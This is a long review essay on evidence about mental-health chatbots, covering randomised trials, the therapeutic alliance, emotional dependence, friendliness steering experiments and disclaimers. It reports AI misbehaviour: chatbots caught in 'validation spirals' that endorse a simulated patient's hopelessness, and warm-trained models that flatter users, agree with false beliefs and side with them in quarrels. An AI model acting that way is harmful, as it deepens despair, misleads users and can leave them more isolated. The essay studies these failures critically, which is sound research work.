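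The result is still awkward for a law like Nevada's, which would bar ChatMind but not ChatGPT. If the two have the same effect on users, the law would need some other justification for treating them differently, such as keeping companies from promising care that nobody is accountable for.

ChatGPT also kept more people engaged, with 62 per cent of those assigned to it completing all nine conversations, compared with 39 per cent for ChatMind. Kuta and colleagues think this may be because ChatMind took extra steps to open and its sessions were more rigid. The participants used GPT-4o, which is several generations behind ChatGPT's current models, and no one has yet repeated the comparison with a newer model.

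### What the pooled trials add

Across many trials, the benefits look smaller than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a November 2026 meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, but under a stricter calculation the effect could have been zero. The reduction in anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations and was not significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk.

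Reviews of chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy report better results for depression but not for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and 0.03 on anxiety across eight. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, which covers 15 trials, shows the same pattern once its figures are adjusted for unpublished studies.

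Talking may be a larger part of treating depression than of treating anxiety. Someone who avoids trains, for example, has to get on one, and a chatbot can only suggest it. This explanation is a guess, and not every review finds that chatbots help more with depression than with anxiety. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found similar benefits for students' depression (0.41) and anxiety (0.44) when chatbots were compared with little or no treatment.

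The same review also pooled two trials in which students talked to either MYLO, a chatbot that psychologists designed to help people solve problems, or Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's sentences back into questions. MYLO had no reliable advantage, but the trials were too small to show that the two programs work equally well. The plausible range for the difference in depression runs from more than half a standard deviation in one direction to nearly a whole one in the other.

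The trials also disagree widely, which an average doesn't show. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found an average benefit of 0.46, but estimated that the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall somewhere between a very large benefit (1.50) and a moderate harm (0.58).

The benefit also may not last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials, which found that improvement peaked at about eight weeks and had largely gone three months later. Nor does offering people a chatbot guarantee any benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which new and expectant mothers with access to a generative chatbot had no less anxiety or depression over a full year.

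### Whether a stronger bond goes with more improvement

The best-reported test of this is *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026). It uses data from CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation and mindfulness to people with cancer. A scripted chatbot called Lumy coaches them each week, celebrates their progress and uses their nickname. Participants rated the alliance in week four and their distress in week ten.

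Among the 117 people with complete data, those with a stronger alliance had slightly less distress later (r = −0.18), after adjustment for initial distress, age, sex and how much they had expected the app to help. The margin of error for this correlation just reaches zero. The correlation is a little weaker than the 0.22 for alliance ratings in the first five sessions of human therapy and the 0.275 for therapy at a distance.

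Of the three parts of the alliance, bond had by far the highest average, 4.04, but its correlation with later distress was only −0.10 and not significant. Agreement on tasks averaged 2.79 and had a correlation of −0.20, and agreement on goals had a correlation of −0.19. People who thought they and Lumy were working on the right things tended to have less distress later. How much they thought Lumy liked them was less closely related to distress, if at all.

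At least a quarter of participants gave the bond the maximum score, which makes any link with distress harder to detect. The difference between −0.10 and −0.20 could also easily be due to chance in a sample this size. But Schläpfer and colleagues cite several studies of other digital treatments that found the same pattern. They suggest that a strong bond may result from early improvement, while agreement on goals and tasks is the basis of treatment.

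*Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) found something similar in Reddit posts about using AI for mental health. Whether a writer felt positive about the AI was almost perfectly associated with whether it had helped with the right tasks (0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1), but hardly at all with the strength of the bond (0.12). The first figure is implausibly high for a psychological finding. Someone who writes "it helped me work out what to do" is expressing both approval and agreement on tasks, so the two labels partly record the same thing. The weak result for bond is harder to explain away, but it concerns people's opinion of the AI and is little evidence about their symptoms.

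Schläpfer and colleagues point out that researchers have collected alliance scores for generative chatbots without checking whether the scores predict anything. One exception is a pilot study of Ash, the therapy app that blocked users in Illinois. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed about 300 users and found that those with a better early alliance had better outcomes. The study had no control group, and two of the four researchers worked for Ash's maker.

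A trial by Anat Schoshani and colleagues, published in April 2026, gave university students in psychological distress either a conversational AI platform or face-to-face group therapy. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), the AI group had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks. Within that group, students who perceived a stronger alliance used the platform more, and the alliance was indirectly associated with improvement. Psychiatric News' *conversational ai may help reduce anxiety in young adults* reports that Schoshani and colleagues still think such systems are best suited to early help or use alongside other care.

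"Indirectly" most naturally means that students who liked the AI talked to it more, and that those who talked to it more got better. This would explain why warmth matters in software, because many people abandon self-help apps. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites drop-out rates as high as 96 per cent when no human guides the users. A chatbot that people enjoy could then help them simply because they keep using it.

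But Schoshani and colleagues couldn't randomly assign the alliance, so early improvement or a student's temperament could explain the link, as in studies of human therapists. Some evidence, mostly from small or uncontrolled studies, suggests that a stronger alliance with a chatbot predicts improvement. There is less evidence that the bond predicts it.

### Relief with hardly any relationship

Many programs help people even though they offer very little of a bond, which suggests that the bond isn't essential. People have long benefited from self-help books, which can't respond to them, and apps that use only scripted text relieve common disorders.

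*Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status* describes a trial of 83 university students in which those who used a chatbot ended up with less depression and anxiety than those who read self-help material, by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. Conversation seems to have added something. It might have been company, but a chatbot, unlike a book, also prompts people to do the exercises and detects when they misunderstand one.

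Generative chatbots had no advantage in alliance over the other conversational programs in the trials, although Yesil reports that they come across as more empathic than scripted ones and keep users more engaged. Yesil thinks simpler systems do equally well for patients, while Kuta and colleagues cite evidence that generative chatbots have larger effects. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* that few studies have compared the two kinds directly, so both opinions rest mainly on comparisons between different trials with different participants.

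Lumy's scores suggest why the alliance might not differ much. Lumy is a scripted chatbot with some carefully written encouragement, and it already scores 4.04 out of 5 for bond, which leaves little room for a more sophisticated chatbot to score higher on the questionnaire.

The closest thing to a test of common factors in a chatbot is a pilot study by the mental health company Spring Health, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot around emotional validation, reflective listening, help with clarifying goals and brief coping prompts, and instructed it to avoid diagnosis and prescriptive advice. A general-purpose chatbot would behave roughly this way under a fairly strict no-therapy rule.

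Over two weeks, depression and anxiety each fell by 0.32 standard deviations among participants who started with symptoms. Users called the chatbot validating and easy to use, but also repetitive and impersonal. But the pilot had no control group, and the researchers had chosen people who were feeling bad at the time. Such people tend to feel somewhat better two weeks later whatever they do. Participants could also earn up to $275. The coping prompts included grounding exercises, so even this chatbot offered more than warmth.

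### Where clinicians find fault

Both users and clinicians can provide evidence about whether a chatbot makes a good therapist. Systematic ratings are less favourable than Allen Frances's praise for the sessions he read. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale meant for human therapists. The chatbot did very well on empathy but struggled to adapt cognitive behavioural techniques to the person it was talking to.

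This matches reports from users of Woebot and Lumy, who gave high ratings for being liked and low ratings for the work itself. Both programs were better at the part of the alliance that seems to predict benefit less well.

A chatbot that is good at empathy and bad at everything else might do harm. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) had a language model play patients with depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts, and used a search procedure to find conversations in which three small, open-source mental health chatbots went wrong. It found 67 ways they could fail. The most common was a "validation spiral", in which the patient says that nothing matters, the chatbot replies that this sounds very hard, the patient confides something darker, and the chatbot validates that too. One chatbot answered "That exhaustion is valid" to a simulated patient who, by the twelfth exchange, saw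 no point in continuing.

Each reply would look fine on its own. All three chatbots had done reasonably well on an ordinary safety test, giving crisis information in response to 85 to 92 per cent of direct statements about suicide. Three practitioners read a selection of the transcripts and all found the spirals concerning, with an average severity of 3.8 out of 5. One psychologist compared the spirals to venting in a journaling app without guidance, and called that "practicing hopelessness".

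The study can't show how often this happens, because the search procedure was rewarded for finding failures. It also doesn't show that validation made anyone worse. The simulated patient's despair may have had little to do with the replies, since expressing more distress was one of its six possible moves. Supportive listening by human therapists outperforms no treatment by more than half a standard deviation, so listening without techniques probably doesn't usually deepen despair. The chatbots were also much weaker than the ones most people use now.

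Even so, the pattern is a warning to anyone drafting a method rule. If a company trains its chatbot to reflect feelings and never question a hopeless thought, because questioning thoughts is cognitive therapy, it makes this kind of conversation more likely. A friend would say at some point that things might not be as bad as they seem, and a sensible rule has to let a chatbot say so too.

### What it would take to show that the bond causes the relief

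None of these trials shows that the bond with a chatbot causes improvement, but the CanRelax figures give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If the whole correlation of −0.18 were causal, strengthening a typical user's alliance by one standard deviation, a large change, would lower their distress by about one point on a 45-point scale. Strengthening only the bond would lower it by about half a point. By comparison, average distress fell by more than four points over the ten weeks. The true effect could be larger if the questionnaire measures the alliance badly, or zero if the correlation has another cause.

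Chatbots can give the same advice in a warm or a neutral style, and an experiment comparing the two could settle this better than more correlations. Nearly 800 people would have to complete the experiment for researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If people dropped out at the same rate as in Kuta and colleagues' trial, researchers would have to start with about 1,250. An experiment of that size would be expensive for a university but not for a company with millions of users.

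A chatbot that ignored a user's grief could do harm, as Kaptchuk's silent acupuncturists may have done. The neutral version should therefore be polite and clear, like a good reference book, without claiming to feel anything.

The warm group would probably also talk for longer. If the study is meant to help decide whether chatbots should be allowed to be warm, it would be a mistake to hold that time constant, even though doing so would isolate the effect of the bond. If warmth helps only because people come back and finish the exercises, it still helps, and a rule against it would take that benefit away.

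## Whether warm chatbots create dependence

Therapists expect some clients to depend on them for a while. The woman who avoids the underground may count the days until her next appointment, and manage her first rides mainly because she can tell someone about them afterwards. Her dependence becomes a problem if, two years later, she still can't board a train without knowing she can report back.

### How therapy limits dependence

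The format of therapy does much to limit a client's dependence on it. A weekly 50-minute session takes up about half a per cent of her week, so she has to get through the rest on her own or with other people. If she and her therapist have agreed on a goal, such as commuting by train by the summer, they can both tell when she has met it. They also expect the sessions to end, and many therapists space out the last few so that the client can practise managing without them.

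Therapists also sometimes withhold comfort. Someone with panic attacks may keep asking whether her heart is healthy. Reassurance calms her for an hour, but then the doubt returns and she has to ask again. Many therapists who treat anxiety will answer once, then help her tolerate the doubt without asking again.

None of this is foolproof. A therapist in private practice earns more from a client who stays, and some treatments go on for years without an agreed end.

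A general-purpose chatbot has almost none of these limits unless its maker adds them. A subscription usually costs the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours. Free plans often cap the number of messages, but the cap doesn't depend on how the user is doing. A late-night conversation about grief rarely has an agreed goal, so there is no clear point at which it has served its purpose. Nobody plans a last conversation, though a company can cause one by withdrawing a model. The chatbot will also reassure the woman about her heart for the fortieth time in the same patient tone as the first.

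### A trial that randomised voice and topic but not time

Several randomised trials have now tested whether chatbots create dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned participants to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters, or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

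In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, voice seemed to protect people somewhat from loneliness and dependence compared with text, though less so among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. These differences were small, and in the revised version, from October, the assigned conditions had no significant effect. An engaging voice is one form of warmth, so the results are modest evidence against the idea that a warmer manner quickly makes people dependent.

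Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Because they chose how much to use it, a third factor could explain the link. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He talks to the chatbot for 25 minutes every evening, and at the end of the month he is lonelier than he was at the start. The breakup caused both the heavy use and the loneliness, and the chatbot may even have helped. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the study, such as a breakup.

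To measure the effect of time spent with a chatbot, researchers would have to assign it, for example by capping one group at five minutes a day and asking another to talk for an hour. Participants in this trial also averaged only about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so we can't learn much from the results about someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night. Participants were a little less lonely on average after four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so they might have become less lonely without one.

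### Turning the friendliness up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied the friendliness itself. They studied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own, confides in the user, and acts invested in the relationship.

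Kirk and colleagues controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one friendly and one distant. They used these pairs to train the steering vector, a single list of numbers v that makes friendly replies more likely when added at a middle layer and less likely when subtracted. If h is the model's internal state at that layer, the model continues from h + λv. Setting λ to +1 gives the friendliest version, −1 gives the coldest, and 0 leaves the model unchanged.

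Users can't easily change a steered model's manner by asking for a different one. When simulated users tried, the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while chatbots that had only been told how to behave shifted by about four points.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones.

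| Outcome | Friendly versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
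| Mood just after a conversation | 2.5 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |

The last result is unusually precise. Its plausible range is only −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out even a small average benefit or harm from friendliness over a month.

Kirk and colleagues assigned warmth at random, and about 1,800 people finished the trial, so it is close to the experiment that research on the alliance lacks. The results suggest that warmth by itself does little for the mental health of the general public. But the participants had not come for help, and the chatbot had no treatment to deliver. The trial doesn't test the narrower idea, supported by Kaptchuk's acupuncture experiment, that a warm manner makes a treatment work better.

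In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by the friendly versions, yet they became sadder about their conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from addiction research to describe this, saying that "wanting" had separated from "liking".

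That comparison may be too strong. The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are often sad when something ends. Agreeing that "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" is also much less serious than dropping one's friends.

Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour, by giving participants the option to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44 per cent did, and the odds were about twice as high as among people in a parallel study who had talked to it only once. The cold versions didn't reliably prevent this, and many people said goodbye even to the coldest one. Of those, 15.8 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5 per cent for any other version.

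Some people may be at more risk than the averages suggest. Kirk and colleagues found that over the month, 23 per cent of participants came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder to leave it. They read this pattern as a sign of dependency forming. If each trend were a coin toss, a quarter of participants would show the pattern by chance, so the 23 per cent isn't alarming by itself. The differences between groups are more informative. The pattern appeared in about one extra person for every 23 who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, and in one for every 11 who also discussed emotional matters.

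People became most attached at a moderate dose of friendliness, λ = 0.5, and the friendliest version put some people off. The researchers also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Newer models tended to be friendlier, and the typical 2025 model was as friendly as a dose of 0.28. Companies were therefore moving towards the level at which people became most attached, whether or not they intended to.

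Memory made little difference to attachment, which weakens the case for the proposal by Dignum and colleagues to make chatbots erase past conversations, at least if the aim is to stop people bonding with them. Even when the chatbots had no memory, participants thought the friendly versions knew them better.

### Loneliness and the choice of comparison

Chatbots look more beneficial when researchers measure loneliness right after a conversation. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily conversations, and feeling heard explained much of it. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two other studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact.

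These findings are compatible with Kirk and colleagues' null result, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without changing how lonely they are a month later.

A longer trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. It found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the games, though with about 90 people in each group it would often have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which should make us cautious about calling every returning user dependent.

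Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that we should judge a chatbot's effect on people against what they would otherwise have been doing. An evening with a chatbot is probably good for someone who would have spent it brooding alone, but bad for someone who would have called his brother.

In Kirk and colleagues' results, whether emotional conversations with a chatbot appear harmful depends on the comparison group. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot once, while the policy debaters had improved. This suggests that the emotional conversations took time from something mildly beneficial and did no direct damage, but the finding is tentative because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people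 between the month-long and single-conversation studies.

Surveys of people who already use AI companions are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Emotional dependence is harmful because it crowds out other relationships in this way. But people may turn to an AI companion because their friendships are already failing. The researchers also asked about companionship differently in the second survey, which makes changes over time harder to trace.

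Users' conversations suggest that reliance might grow out of a chatbot's support. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants expressed dependence after they had confided a problem and the chatbot had supported them. One man kept returning to a character called Psychologist for advice about a girl he liked. Another participant felt sad about venting to an AI and believed there was nobody else to turn to.

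Relief and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study that sorted AI companion users into types, including one called "satisfied dependents". These users were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use, so a regulator who measured only loneliness would count them as a success.

### What Anthropic's usage data can show

Companies can study real conversations, whereas trials pay their participants and surveys rely on what people remember or admit. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, drew on about 4.5 million randomly sampled conversations from two weeks that April. Roughly 130,000 of them (2.9 per cent) were "affective" conversations, in which people turn to Claude out of emotional or psychological need, for example for counselling, coaching or company. Companionship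 and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent of the total.

The share depends on the definition. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations. About 6 per cent of them asked for personal advice, including advice about careers and money.

Anthropic had a small Claude model do the sorting. According to the appendix to the 2025 study, one category was "psychotherapy or counseling", which included assessment, diagnosis and treatment as well as help with coping. Anthropic first kept psychotherapy and counselling apart but merged them because they overlapped so much. Anyone who enforces a method rule by scanning transcripts would have the same difficulty.

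Claude pushed back in fewer than 10 per cent of coaching and counselling conversations, usually to protect the person's well-being. The classifier counted any objection or refusal as pushback. The low rate could mean that Claude was too agreeable, or that most people said nothing that called for an objection, as might happen when someone is planning a career change.

People also tended to sound slightly more positive at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. Anthropic took conversations with at least six user messages and compared the tone of the first three with that of the last three, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare. This is some evidence that such conversations do not routinely end in despair.

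It is poor evidence of benefit, however. The classifier rated only how people expressed themselves, not what they talked about. Its instructions gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. That is a consistent way to score tone, but the sentence would alarm a clinician. People also often end a conversation by saying thank you, which could count as positive sentiment even if the conversation didn't help them.

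The study also can't show lasting effects. The man who lost his job could feel a little more cheerful after each night's conversation and still be lonelier months later. The study had no comparison group, and its sample contained an average of at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, so Anthropic could not follow people from one week to the next. Like OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of attachment, it is a snapshot.

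According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), Anthropic noticed that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, though people had not come for that. In therapy, an agreed goal helps to prevent this kind of drift.

### Warmth, flattery and disagreement

If warm chatbots are also more agreeable, people could come to rely on them for approval as well as comfort. Like a friend who always agrees, such a chatbot could be pleasant to talk to but give poor advice.

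Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model warmer also makes it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or endorse what they say. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

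The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In the researchers' example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and a warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The consequences are much worse if a model agrees with a depressed person who says that everyone would be better off without them.

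Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' lower accuracy. Training the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so training in general did not cause the drop. Nearly all the warm models scored as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

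The experiment shows that one simple way of making a model warm also makes it less reliable. Companies may use more sophisticated methods, and all five models tested date from 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn this association from people, who often soften the truth to be kind.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattery affects users. They found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. In their most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

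Participants who had the flattering chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. This could become a cycle, since a man who doesn't make up with his brother has one less person to talk to and more reason to go back to the chatbot. But "dependence" in the paper's title means a stated intention to return after one conversation, and the researchers didn't check whether participants actually returned. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what participants had done, so we can't tell how a neutral reply would compare.

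In another experiment, with 804 participants, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately. People imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and that either took their side or didn't. Whether the reply took their side affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. Its tone had no significant effect on either.

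So warmth and flattery are separate, but simple methods of training for warmth tend to increase both. This also complicates Kirk and colleagues' results. Their steering vector raised the model's sycophancy on a standard test from 37 per cent at the coldest setting they tried to 89 per cent at the friendliest, though both settings were slightly more extreme than those in the main trial. Participants may therefore have become attached partly because the model agreed with them.

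Good therapists are warm but still disagree with their clients. When disagreement strains the alliance, they try to repair it, as the therapist did when he asked his client what exactly seemed silly about the thought diary.

Chatbots tend to handle the same moment worse. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9 per cent of the others. People pushed back most often over relationship advice, where Claude gets only one side of the story. Anthropic thinks that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when users push back, and has built practice scenarios from such conversations to train out the sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. A company with a strict no-therapy policy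 might hesitate to do that, although it would make the chatbot safer.

### Whether comfort and dependence can be separated

Users can probably get some of the benefit without the dependence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendliness increased attachment but did not make the chatbot more helpful. In the CanRelax study, agreement on tasks was more closely associated with later relief than the bond was. A company could therefore stop its chatbot from claiming a life of its own, saying that it misses the user, or automatically taking their side, and lose little of what helps people. The chatbot could still be kind and listen carefully.

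Nobody knows how much this would reduce dependence, because Kirk and colleagues varied all the friendly behaviours together. A better trial would separately vary the chatbot's tone, its agreement with users and its claims to have feelings, run for several months, and record how much time people spend with friends and family.

Relief from loneliness is hard to separate from dependence. If a man feels less lonely because the chatbot makes him feel heard, he will go back for more of that. A less appealing chatbot would give him less reason to return, but also less relief. His returning matters little if he also sees his friends, but it is a serious concern if he has stopped ringing his brother.

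Therapists face the same problem and usually address it while staying warm. They agree with the client on what he wants to change, give him things to try between sessions, and plan for the sessions to end. A chatbot could similarly agree with the man that he will ring his brother on Sunday, ask on Monday how it went, and suggest fewer conversations as he sees more of other people. But agreed goals, tasks and a planned ending are much of what distinguishes therapy from comfort, so a strict rule against therapy methods could forbid the steps that would help him need the chatbot less, while still allowing it to console him every night.

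## Whether saying "this is not therapy" changes the effect

A company that doesn't want to change how its chatbot talks can instead add a disclaimer saying that the chatbot is an AI, is not a therapist, or doesn't replace care. Disclaimers cost little to add, and several states already require them in some form. Their effect depends partly on which misunderstanding they correct.

A user who thinks a person is typing needs to hear "I am an AI". But the man who lost his job may already know this and still think that the chatbot is qualified to treat depression, that it must keep his secrets, or that someone will step in if he says he wants to die. "I am not a therapist" is at least relevant to those beliefs. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* calls overestimating what a chatbot can do as a therapist "therapeutic misconception". It notes that describing companion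 chatbots with words like "compassionate" may encourage the mistake, though only two of the articles it covers mention the problem.

Either notice could change what the man believes, how the conversation makes him feel, or what he does next. He might read "I am not a therapist", believe it, find the chatbot just as comforting, and still not ring a doctor.

### Confiding in a program that rearranges sentences

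ELIZA imitated a Rogerian therapist by looking for keywords in what a person typed and rebuilding the sentence around them. Weizenbaum (1966) compares it to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" to seem interested.

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) writes that his secretary asked to try his program. She had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences, she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. In a 1976 book, which Berry and Ciston (2024) quote, he wrote that he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it.

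The story is weak evidence. Weizenbaum doesn't report what she typed or whether it helped her, and she may have wanted her boss out of the room for many other reasons. Berry and Ciston, who have tried to identify her, wondered whether he had invented her, though they later became fairly sure of her name. If the story is accurate, it shows that someone can know she is talking to a machine and still want to confide in it. Some of ELIZA's other users were hard to convince that it wasn't human, so they would have learned something from an "I am an AI" notice.

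Writers who retell the ELIZA story often leave out the instructions Weizenbaum gave new users, which were roughly the opposite of a "not a therapist" notice. He had them imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of that role. If they stepped out of it, the replies quickly got worse.

He also explained why the role helped. If a patient mentions a boat ride and a psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, and so feels heard. On this account, users supply much of the understanding themselves because they think they have a therapist's role to interpret. A "not a therapist" notice might therefore weaken the feeling of being understood in a way that "I am an AI" would not. The effect is probably smaller with current chatbots because they can respond sensibly to what users say.

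### The same message under two labels

Psychologists have since measured how much it matters whether people think a supportive message comes from a person. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it. AI-generated messages made people feel more heard than human ones did, and the AI was better at detecting emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they thought a message came from AI.

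When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans, according to a summary of the experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The AI label made people feel less heard by about as much as the AI's better wording had made them feel more heard.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, in which AI generated every reply and only the label varied. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) describes one of these studies, in which 725 people wrote about a recent emotional experience. They then waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing back. Those who thought a person had replied rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who thought an AI had.

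Zhao repeated this study for a university class, with a different language model and 272 people in the final analysis, and found a somewhat larger difference. A separate study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found a similar difference for medical advice.

| Study | What people rated | Advantage of the human label (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy | 0.34 |
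| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Mutual warmth, uplift and trust | 0.43 |
| Zhao | Empathy | 0.47 |
| Zhao | Mutual warmth, uplift and trust | 0.37 |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement* | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement* | Reliability of medical advice | 0.28 |

In the medical study, a label naming both a human and an AI as the source did no better than one naming AI alone. Users may therefore give a company little credit for having clinicians check its chatbot's replies.

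People seem to feel much of the empathy in a reply even when they think an AI wrote it. In Zhao's replication, people who thought an AI had replied gave it more than 8 out of 10 for empathy, compared with about 9 for a supposed human. These scores can't be used to calculate what share of the effect remains, because people might give 8 to any polite reply. Zhao would have needed a group that received a reply with no empathy in it.

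An AI label affects some parts of perceived empathy more than others. Rubin and colleagues found that the label's effect came mainly from replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. In Zhao's study, the label significantly lowered ratings of those two qualities, but its effect on ratings of understanding narrowly missed significance. People seem more willing to believe that software understands them than that it cares about them. Of the four replies the man might have received on his first night, an AI label would probably weaken the sympathetic sentence the most and the practical advice the least.

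Some of the relief may not depend on the listener. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites a study in which people benefited emotionally and psychologically from confiding during a 25-minute conversation, whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a person. This fits Wampold's idea that expressing difficult emotions is itself healthy. Saying "this is not therapy" would remove that benefit only if it stopped people from confiding.

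The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people still tend to choose a human over an AI when they have the choice, even when they rate the AI's replies as more empathic or have to wait for the human. At three in the morning, people often don't have that choice.

Each of these experiments compares people who think an AI wrote to them with people who think a human did, so none shows what happens when a company adds a notice to its chatbot. Someone who opens ChatGPT to talk about a bad day already knows they are talking to an AI, so any resulting loss of felt empathy happens before a notice appears.

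### Notices that tell people something new

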